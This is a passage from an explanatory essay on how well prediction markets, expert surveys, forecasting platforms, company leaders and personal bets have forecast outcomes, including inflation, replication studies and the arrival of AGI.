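The difference between 75 and 68 could easily be chance. But the markets' average error (the gap between the forecast and an outcome of 0 or 1) was significantly smaller, at 0.384 compared with 0.423 for the survey. Most of that lead came from prices being closer to 0 or 1 than the average survey answers were. When Gordon and colleagues counted each survey answer as a yes or no and used the share of yeses as the forecast, the survey's error fell to 0.39. This removed most of the markets' advantage, much as extremizing did for the prediction polls.

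A simple rule based on p-values also did about as well as the traders. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the one observed, so a lower one is stronger evidence. Findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated about 74% of the time, and the others 28%. Predicting that only the first group would replicate would therefore have been right for about 75 of the 103 findings, the same as the market.

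*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes a project that could measure what traders add to such a rule, because it started each market at a price calculated from the p-value. The starting prices had an accuracy of 0.64, where 1 is perfect. The final prices scored 0.61, and so did a survey. The margins of error overlap, so the traders may not have made the forecasts worse, but there is no sign that they improved them.

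Scientists' bets and survey answers are so similar that one is unlikely to be much more accurate than the other. Across the 103 findings, prices and average answers had a correlation of 0.84. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, a later project, the correlation was 0.90. Both methods were also too optimistic. The average price implied that 63% of the findings would replicate and the average survey answer 61%, but only 49% did. Betting didn't remove scientists' optimism about their own field, so it may not remove the optimism of AI researchers or AI investors either.

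### Inflation, jobs and interest rates

Economic statistics are a harder test for markets, because economists forecast them for a living. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, compared Kalshi's prices since 2022 with the Bloomberg consensus, a survey of economists shortly before each official release, and with the price of federal funds futures. Large investors use these futures to bet on, or protect themselves against, changes in the US central bank's interest rate. The table gives average errors in percentage points on the day of each announcement. Kalshi's forecast here is the median of the distribution that its prices imply.

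| Variable | Rival forecast | Rival's error | Kalshi's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation | Bloomberg consensus | 0.081 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation (without food and energy) | Bloomberg consensus | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| Unemployment rate | Bloomberg consensus | 0.109 | 0.107 |
| Federal funds rate | Futures | 0.010 | 0.000 |

Kalshi's lead over the Bloomberg consensus on headline inflation is statistically significant, but only at the 10% level. Diercks and colleagues made 18 comparisons between the two, using three versions of Kalshi's forecast and two measures of error. Kalshi did significantly better in three, all on headline inflation, and significantly worse in none. At the 10% level, one or two of the 18 might be significant by chance. On core inflation and unemployment, the traders and the economists were about equally accurate.

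Kalshi's perfect score on interest rates is less impressive than it looks because it depends on a single meeting, in September 2024, when people disagreed about whether the Federal Reserve would cut rates by a quarter of a point or a half. Kalshi's traders thought a half-point cut was slightly more likely, and they were right. Futures prices give only the average expected rate. When traders are divided, that average falls between the two outcomes, so it can't be exactly right. Kalshi's own average had the same typical error as the futures, 0.010.

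At longer horizons, Kalshi has no clear lead. About 150 days before a decision, its errors were very similar to those of professionals in the New York Fed's Survey of Market Expectations. The paper compares Kalshi's traders with the better-known Survey of Professional Forecasters only on how worried they were about 2025, not on accuracy. Kalshi's prices implied higher probabilities of severe outcomes, such as inflation above 4% or a shrinking economy. That could mean its traders were more alert, more nervous, or keener to own contracts that would pay out in a bad year.

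Kalshi's stronger advantages over surveys are speed and detail. In the summer of 2025, remarks by two Federal Reserve governors raised the market's implied chance of a July rate cut to 25%, and a strong employment report soon lowered it. A survey published every six weeks would have missed both changes. Kalshi also gives a probability for each possible outcome, while many surveys collect only a best guess.

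*Do Macro Variables, Asset Markets, or Surveys Forecast Inflation Better?*, an older study by Andrew Ang, Geert Bekaert and Min Wei (2007), found that surveys forecast inflation more accurately than statistical models of past inflation, models based on economic activity, or models that inferred expected inflation from bond yields. The bond-yield models did rather badly. Even a survey of ordinary households was nearly as accurate as the surveys of professionals.

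The two studies used different kinds of price, so their results don't really conflict. A Kalshi contract pays out on the inflation figure itself. A bond yield combines expected inflation with the return that lenders want after inflation and some compensation for risk, and a researcher needs a model to separate them. If the model is wrong, the forecast will be wrong even if every bond trader expects the right number. This problem is worse for anyone inferring an AI timeline from bond yields or share prices, because AI is only one of many things that move them.

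### Forecasting technology

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of market prices against expert forecasts of when a technology would arrive. Such a test would need many technologies, each with a traded contract and an expert survey about the same milestone, and enough years to see which forecasts were right. The prediction market Kalshi, for example, opened only in 2021. The argument for trusting prices over experts on the date of AGI therefore relies on evidence from other kinds of questions.

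Some evidence suggests that experts can be beaten at forecasting technology, but it comes from statistical models rather than markets. *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition* (Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues, 2021) examines forecasts of what six energy technologies would cost in 2019. Some came from earlier structured interviews with experts. The researchers produced the others with two kinds of simple trend model, using only data available at the time. One kind assumes that costs fall by a steady percentage each year, and the other that they fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles.

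The models' middle estimates were closer to the real costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges contained the real cost much more often. The experts were overconfident as well as too pessimistic. But the models also underestimated progress in almost every technology, because it was faster than past trends suggested.

If anything, this suggests that a survey of AI experts should first have to beat a trend line, which the replication traders did not clearly do. It doesn't count in favor of markets, because no market prices were involved. Costs are also easier to extrapolate than arrival dates, because solar panels have a price every year, whereas the arrival of AGI is a single event and people disagree about what level a trend line would have to reach to count as AGI.

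Prices on a few live contracts can be compared with specialists' forecasts. In June 2026, Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reported a 34% chance on Polymarket and 32% on Kalshi that 2026 would be the hottest year on record. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the research organisation Berkeley Earth, put the chance at 28%. For the second-hottest year, Polymarket's figure was 60% and Hausfather's was 67%.

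The traders may have been reading Hausfather, who publishes running projections from satellite-era climate data. Also, the year isn't over, and a single result can't show which of two such similar forecasts was better.

The market on quantum computers is closer to the AGI question, because it concerns when a machine will first be able to do something. Polymarket's traders gave a 3% chance that a quantum computer would work out the private key to an existing Bitcoin address by the end of 2026, and 16% by the end of 2027. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, thought those dates were probably too optimistic, although he said some specialists consider this possible within a few years. Chloe Martindale, who studies cryptography at the University of Bristol, said the necessary breakthrough could come this year or in 30 years.

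Neither deadline has passed as of early December 2026, so the forecasts can't be scored yet. Scoring them would be hard anyway, since neither specialist gave a probability. The 3% is also less informative than it seems, because a trader who thought the feat impossible had little reason to bet against it. They could have paid 97 cents for the other side of the bet and waited seven months to earn 3 cents, which isn't much better than interest on savings.

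Market prices often overstate the chance of unlikely, frightening events for a while after bad news. When hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket's price implied a 19% chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year. By June the price had fallen to 5%, with about $14 million traded. An infectious-disease researcher called the risk "very, very low". Bill Hanage, an epidemiologist at Harvard, thought that bets like these mostly show how the public feels.

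### When to trust the price

The cases in which prices did well have several things in common. No study has tested all of them together, so the list below is a judgement about what made those markets work, and each item is a matter of degree. A price deserves more weight than a survey of specialists when:

1. **People can check the outcome.** In Dreber's markets everyone knew beforehand what would count as a successful replication, and Kalshi's inflation contracts pay out on an official statistic. Many AI contracts are worse in this respect. Asterisk (2026), in a study of Kalshi and Polymarket by a former chief technology officer of the forecasting site Metaculus, criticises weekly contracts on the "best" AI. They depend on Arena, a website where users vote between models' answers, so their prices forecast a popularity contest.

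2. **The date is near.** Dreber and colleagues chose replications that were due within two months of the trading. Kalshi's significant wins in the study by Diercks and colleagues came on the day of the announcement, and 150 days earlier it was only level with the professionals. Long contracts also tie up traders' money, which leaves them with less reason to correct a wrong price.

3. **Informed people exist and are free to trade.** Newhard points out that the landmark US court ruling against trading on inside information came 12 years after Castle Bravo, so people who knew about the government's plans for lithium could buy the shares. But a market can't collect knowledge that nobody has. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes in the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's next-generation social science programme* reports on 39 researchers who bet on 22 hypotheses in newly designed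 experiments. Neither the prices nor a survey predicted the results well. The replication traders had at least had an earlier result to judge.

4. **There is enough money to reward research.** A stake of $100 was plenty for psychologists who already knew the literature. It's different when traders have to go and find things out. Asterisk describes Kalshi's early contracts on Covid-19, which attracted about $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one of them implied a 3% chance that German cases would pass 35,000 in a particular week of December 2021, and they did. Among the contracts that Asterisk studied, more trading went with better accuracy only for those that lasted at least 90 days. That may be because slow questions take more research, though it could also be that the busiest long contracts were easier.

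5. **The payoff keeps its value if the event happens.** The extreme case is the one in Chen's model, where an AI leap may leave nobody alive to collect. The Bitcoin contract has a mild version of this problem. Polymarket pays winners in a cryptocurrency, and a machine that could take someone's Bitcoin might be able to take their winnings too. Contracts on inflation or on psychology experiments have nothing of the kind.

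6. **Few people want the asset as insurance.** In mid-2025, options on SOFR, a US overnight lending rate, implied that the likeliest outcome for the autumn was no interest-rate cut. Kalshi's prices and the New York Fed's survey both gave more weight to a cut. Diercks and colleagues suspect that large investors with a lot of bonds were buying protection against rates staying high, which would have pushed up the price of that outcome. (Some of the gap was technical, because SOFR had been running about 0.06 points above the federal funds rate.) The Federal Reserve cut rates in both September and October. AI shares may have the same problem, if many investors share the paralegal's motive.

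A price that fails some of these tests may still be worth combining with a survey. Writing in Advisor Perspectives, the Bloomberg columnist Aaron Brown reworked Good Judgment's comparison of superforecasters' and Polymarket's forecasts of central bank decisions. The best combination gave Polymarket 40% of the weight and was more accurate than either alone. Brown chose the weights after seeing the results, which makes the combination look somewhat better than it would have been in practice.

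Ang and colleagues also tried combining the surveys with other forecasts, in their case for inflation, and found that it added little. Polymarket's traders were betting directly on the central banks' decisions, while bond investors had to consider many things besides inflation.

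## Public forecasts of AI: surveys, forecasting platforms and company leaders

A contract on the date of AGI would fail several of those tests, but researchers can still ask people when they expect AGI. A survey can collect a probability for each date, and the answers don't have to be adjusted for the effects of interest rates or fear of unemployment. It can also include researchers who would never trade, and cover human extinction, which no contract can price. In the IARPA tournament, people who were scored on the probabilities they stated were about as accurate as people who traded.

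But those forecasters soon learned how accurate they were, while AGI forecasters have had no such feedback. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that no AGI forecasts have resolved, so nobody's calibration can be checked. The best available substitute is the same groups' record on shorter-term questions about AI.

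### Who makes the forecasts, and what they can lose

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals. The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, which followed the launch of ChatGPT.

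AI Impacts ran its newest survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The forecast date had moved to 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. About 10% of the invited researchers replied, and they lose nothing if their forecasts turn out to be wrong. People at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds people to invite.

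On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, users can lose points. The site scores their predictions and tracks their performance, which gives them a reason to update when the news changes. Its main AGI question, open since August 2020, asks when a single system will meet a list of conditions. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test against a questioner who is trying to expose it, show expertise in many fields, and put together a physical object from instructions. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* records that the median forecast moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within about a year, between 2022 and 2023. (For a weaker version of AGI, the date went from about 2050 in early 2020 to January 2026 over three years.)

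The median for the main question then moved to April 2030 in one snapshot of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). That forecast was wide, with a quarter of the probability before October 2026 and a quarter after April 2038. By 26 February 2026 the median had moved later, to April 2033, according to a copy of the page cited by the Longterm Wiki.

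The stakes on Metaculus are small. Human entrants in the site's summer 2026 contest shared $5,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One developer whose AI forecaster missed the top five had meanwhile turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi. Metaculus forecasters may also wait a long time to earn points for predicting AGI, since the question closes on 24 December 2199.

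The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, has run two projects that recruit people more carefully. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on questions about threats to humanity. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the superforecasters' median date for an "advanced AI" that passes a list of tests similar to Metaculus's was 2060. The AI specialists' median was 2046, although only nine of them answered.

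The second project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asks the same people new questions about once a month for three years, so the institute can eventually work out who has been accurate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, with superforecasters and members of the public answering alongside them.

### How much the wording matters

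AI Impacts asked some of its respondents a different question, about when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date for full automation of labor was 2164 in the 2022 survey, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in the newest round. These dates have always been at least 56 years later than those for the tasks question, even though machines that could do every task should be able to do all or nearly all jobs. Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. Respondents may have answered the jobs question after thinking about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated.

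How the question is asked affects the forecast, even for a single definition. Some respondents named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machine intelligence, and others gave a probability for each of several fixed years. In 2023, the 50% point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second.

The newest LEAP forecast is also easy to misread, because its median date for AGI assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100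 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so it passes 50% somewhere in the late 2050s.

| Forecasters | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
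| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| Metaculus users, February 2026 | One system passes a list of tests, including a physical one | April 2033 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |

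The superforecasters in the persuasion tournament gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, even though that allowed 20 more years. The survey used a stricter definition, which required cheap AI that could fully replace human labor or change the world as much as that would, and it offered no reward for accuracy. We can't tell how much each difference mattered.

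*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a critique of LEAP, describes the most extreme case, which comes from an earlier study by the same institute. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among people who answered with a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, among those who answered in the form "1 in X". Traders can also misread the terms of a question, but they can lose money by doing so.

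Changes in one group's answer to a question are more informative than differences between groups, because the wording stays the same. In 2016, the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave 2061 as the date for machine intelligence, and that date has moved earlier in every round since. A forecaster who has already taken the evidence into account shouldn't be able to predict which way she will revise next. Three revisions in the same direction therefore suggest that researchers react too slowly, though they don't prove it, since AI may have surprised them each time.

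### Paying for forecasts of other people's forecasts

A scoring rule can't grade a forecast until the outcome is known, and forecasters don't want to wait until 2060 to be paid. In 2021, Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed a method called reciprocal scoring that avoids this wait. The organiser splits capable forecasters into two panels and asks each person to predict the other panel's median forecast. Those who come closest earn the most, and the organiser can pay them the same week.

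The scheme relies on each panel believing that the other is competent and trying to find the truth. Suppose a forecaster believes this, thinks the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%, and has no reason to think that she and the other panel have different information. Her best guess at the other panel's answer is then also 40%. Its members can reason the same way about her panel, so everyone does best by working out the truth as well as they can.

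Paying forecasters to match another panel's forecast can discourage them from revealing what only they know. An engineer who has seen an unreleased model might put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 40%, but expect the other panel, which hasn't seen the model, to say 10%. She will earn most by saying 10%, so the organiser is paying her to withhold the information that made her forecast valuable. Forecasters could also all repeat the last published median and collect full payment without thinking about the question.

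The persuasion tournament measured how well participants predicted each other's forecasts. Those who did this better tended to give lower estimates of catastrophic risk, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki. That would be reassuring if they also predicted events better, but the tournament gives some reason to doubt this for AI. Participants forecast when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The domain experts gave 8.6% to the outcome that occurred, gold-level performance in July 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%, so paying an expert to match the superforecasters would have made the expert's forecast less accurate.

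LEAP had a related problem. One of its early questions asked panelists to predict what their fellow panelists would later say about how fast AI had progressed, but the Forecasting Research Institute reported the answers as if they were probabilities of fast or slow progress. The two can be very different, since a panelist who is certain that progress will be rapid but expects a quarter of the panel to deny it should answer 75%. After readers pointed out the mistake, the institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that had announced the results.

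### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities each group gave in 2022 to the AI results that occurred. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

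| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the figures for the three tests are the chances forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, a well-calibrated group would average about 50% over many such questions. Both groups were far below that, and the superforecasters were much further below.

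The experts may have done better because they understood AI, or because specialists tend to expect a lot of their own technology. The climate questions suggest the second explanation. Experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists aren't always too optimistic, though, since experts on energy costs overestimated them in the study by Meng and colleagues. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual in either group was no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend.

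A more enthusiastic group predicted AI benchmark scores well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines the predictions of 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest website, mostly after seeing it on X or in the site's newsletter. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. They slightly overestimated the best score on a test of fixing real software bugs (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and underestimated it on a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual).

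They did worse on what AI would do outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these three forecasts was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

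The LEAP panel has underestimated AI as well. In the spring 2026 round, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year, the best model would complete software tasks that take a skilled human 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's Mythos model could complete 3.1-hour tasks at that success rate.

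Nearly everyone underestimated how soon AI would solve a major problem in mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions, each with a $1 million reward. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median forecast in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey was that AI would solve a problem of that kind in about 2054. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Todd himself, who sits on the LEAP panel and has published short AI timelines for years, had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%.

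Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Todd estimates that developments these leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

Specialists have forecast AI more accurately than generalists, even though generalists have the better record on world affairs. This is weaker evidence about AGI than it looks, because the questions all depended on how fast AI improved over the same few years. The results are therefore far from independent, and anyone inclined to expect fast progress did well on most of the questions. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machine intelligence by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected it later. In the persuasion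 tournament, accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk.

### Reputation and contests

An expert may also have reasons to publish a forecast that differs from what she believes. In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen modelled two such reasons, which push forecasts in opposite directions.

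The first is a wish to look well informed. Suppose the public consensus puts AGI in 2046, and a researcher has private evidence pointing to 2030. If she finds the two equally reliable, her honest forecast is the midpoint, 2038. Her listeners will work backwards from 2038 and infer that her evidence pointed to 2030. When AGI arrives, they will judge her by how close her evidence was to the actual date. She expects that date to be 2038, so she wants them to believe her evidence pointed to 2038. To give that impression, she must forecast 2042, halfway between 2038 and the consensus.

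Her listeners will eventually recognize this, adjust for it and stop believing exact dates, much as listeners did with the insider in Wolitzky's example. In equilibrium she can convey only something vague, such as "sooner than most people think".

In a contest, forecasters have the opposite incentive, because a correct answer wins more when fewer people gave it. Suppose a $1,000 prize will be shared among everyone who names the right decade for AGI, and 80 entrants will name the 2040s and 20 the 2030s. A new entrant thinks the 2040s have a 60% chance and the 2030s 40%. She can expect $600/81, or about $7, from naming the 2040s and $400/21, or about $19, from naming the 2030s, so she will name the decade she thinks less likely. A commentator competing for attention has much the same incentive, because a forecast attracts less attention when many others have already made it.

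It's hard to find either effect in the data. Experts did expect progress to be slower than it was, which fits the reputation model if slow progress was the consensus. But respondents to AI Impacts' anonymous survey made the same mistake with no reputation at stake, so misjudgement would also explain it. The changes to timelines in November 2026 are similarly ambiguous. After METR reported that AI was improving rapidly at AI research, the AI Futures Project (the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*) shortened its timelines, and so did others. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the new dates were mostly an improvement, but that people should have made many of these changes months earlier. The forecasters may have been waiting for a respectable report to justify the change, or they may just have found METR more convincing than the companies.

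### What company leaders say

The heads of AI companies have a more obvious motive to predict short timelines, which attract investors, recruits and attention. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's remark that some of the grander claims are made with marketing in mind. This motive makes leaders' statements less trustworthy than survey answers, but the statements are also better informed, because leaders see models before outsiders do and partly control how fast the work goes.

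Public forecasts from late 2026 differ in how much they commit the speaker to. In October, The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg was more exact. Digg reported on 25 November that he gave "Minimal AGI" a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028. That term suggests a lower bar than Hassabis's definition, so the two may not be predicting the same thing.

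Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave no date for AGI in his announcement of 30 November, but Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A delay costs a company more than an essay does, and it makes more sense for someone who thinks dangerous AI is near. But it could also appeal to customers and regulators, and a six-week delay is compatible with a wide range of expected dates for AGI.

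Readers can try to correct for a known bias in leaders' forecasts. If the events leaders predict take one to three times as long as they say, as Todd's comparison suggests, then Hassabis's two to three years become two to nine, or roughly late 2028 to 2035. But this applies a rule about six-month predictions to a much longer forecast, where it may not hold. The correction would also stop working if leaders noticed it and named even earlier dates to compensate.

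Leaders risk some embarrassment when their forecasts fail. By 4 September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions about AI and counted four as wrong. The wrong ones included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and one by OpenAI's Sam Altman about AI agents joining the workforce. These results are consistent with Todd's more favourable verdict, because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as wrong, while Todd treats it as a near miss. The ledger also covers only 11 forecasts, chosen because they were high-profile. None of the wrong predictions seems to have lost the speaker much investment.

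A public record of forecasts is most useful when it defines what they mean. The investor Nathan Benaich grades the predictions in his *State of AI Report* every year. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, he judged two of the previous year's ten predictions correct, five partly correct and three wrong, and he counts a prediction with several conditions as correct only if all of them hold. But the last prediction in the October 2026 edition is just "AGI 2027", with no definition, so Benaich will have to decide what it meant before he can grade it next year.

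Legg's forecast will be easier to use, provided he settles before the deadline what counts as Minimal AGI. A sceptic might give Minimal AGI before 2028 a 10% chance, compared with Legg's 65%. If it happens by then, the odds shift towards Legg's view by a factor of 6.5 (65 to 10). If it doesn't, they shift towards the sceptic's by a factor of about 2.6 (90 to 35). If both had said only that AGI might come soon, neither outcome would have helped us choose between their views.

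## Personal bets on AI and on human extinction

Two people who disagree about AI can bet on it, so that whoever is wrong loses money. The economist Alex Tabarrok defended betting of this kind in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (Marginal Revolution, 2012). The election forecaster Nate Silver had offered one of his critics a bet on that year's US presidential race, and editors at the New York Times, which carried his blog, disapproved. Tabarrok replied that willingness to bet signals honest belief, because a bet costs a bluffer more than it costs someone who means what he says. This difference in cost is Spence's condition for an informative signal.

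Tabarrok also answered the worry that a forecaster who had bet on Obama would start to favour him. Silver's model gave odds of between 3 and 4 to 1 on Obama winning. If Silver believed those odds, he should have been willing to take either side of a bet at those odds and let a coin decide which.

A bet may reveal nothing about someone's beliefs if they have offset it elsewhere. Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* recounts how the economist Noah Smith made bets with two people who each thought he was an idiot to accept, when he had arranged the bets so that he couldn't lose. In *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013), Smith argued that people mistakenly judge the risk of a single asset instead of everything a person holds. Tabarrok answered that most personal bets are hard to offset because nobody else trades the same thing. Most bets on AI are hard to offset for the same reason.

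### Simon, Ehrlich and the price of metals

In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected a growing population to run short of resources, bet the economist Julian Simon that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would rise by 1990. Simon let him choose the metals. Their average price fell by 36%, even though the world gained 850 million people, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, according to Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet*.

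Simon was probably lucky to win, though people who like betting often cite the bet as a victory for his view of the world. Economists later checked all 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won about 62% of them. The periods overlap, so one long boom in metal prices counts many times. The winner also depends on the length of the bet. In *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, Kirchner calculates that Simon would have been ahead for the first 99 years of a bet made in 1900, but that by 2024 only copper and nickel were cheaper than at the start.

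Ehrlich didn't change his mind. Meadows quotes him as saying that the bet didn't mean anything, and that he worried more about the planet's shrinking capacity to absorb what people do to it. Metal prices don't measure that capacity, so his complaint is fair, but he had accepted them as the test. People who bet on AGI have the same problem, since they must bet on something they can check and may win or lose because of which measure they chose.

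### Bets on what AI can do

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made the oldest of the well-known AI bets in 2002. Kurzweil bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning that it could pass for a human in a typed conversation, and Kapor bet against it. Each staked $10,000, and the total will go to a charity of the winner's choice. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules, and the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

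The bet is still open. In October 2025, forecasters gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance on a Metaculus question that Barnett (2020) posted. On the same site, the median date for an AI to pass a long Turing test against well-informed judges was May 2029, which implies a chance not far above 50% by the end of that year. The odds still seem to depend a good deal on which Turing test people have in mind. We can't infer from the bet what either man thinks today, because they took their positions 24 years ago.

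The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, made a more detailed bet in December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of that year. They are roughly as follows:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes.
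2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventions.
4. Master almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases.
6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.
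10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check.

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is 20,000/22,000, or 91%, so the odds suggest that he was very confident. Readers can infer almost nothing about Marcus's beliefs from the odds, because he should have accepted even if he thought AI had a 90% chance of succeeding. He and Brundage added a note warning readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

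The stakes are also smaller than they look. Both men promised to donate their own amounts no matter who wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

The judges haven't ruled on any task, and neither side appears to have conceded. The results of 2026 bear most directly on tasks 9 and 10. Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that in August an OpenAI model produced new results on ten long-standing mathematical problems and then wrote each argument in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Willison (2026) puts the cost at less than $2,000 per problem. The bet allows about $1 million of computing for each task, so cost is not an obstacle. But the model was translating its own arguments, while the bet requires AI to translate 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and succeed on all of them. AI can very probably pass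 that test before the deadline, if it can't already, but the judges would still need to see it done.

Whether AI has completed task 9, a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery, depends on what the judges count as science. In July an AI model resolved a problem that had been open since 1939 (Roytburg 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*), and the Navier–Stokes result followed in September. Both are discoveries of the highest rank, but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. Zvi reports in *AI #191* that in October 58% of Anthropic's staff expected its model Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027, and he thought the figure should have been above 95%. Brundage can fail two tasks and still win, so if the judges reject the books and the screenplays, he'll need all the others, including task 9.

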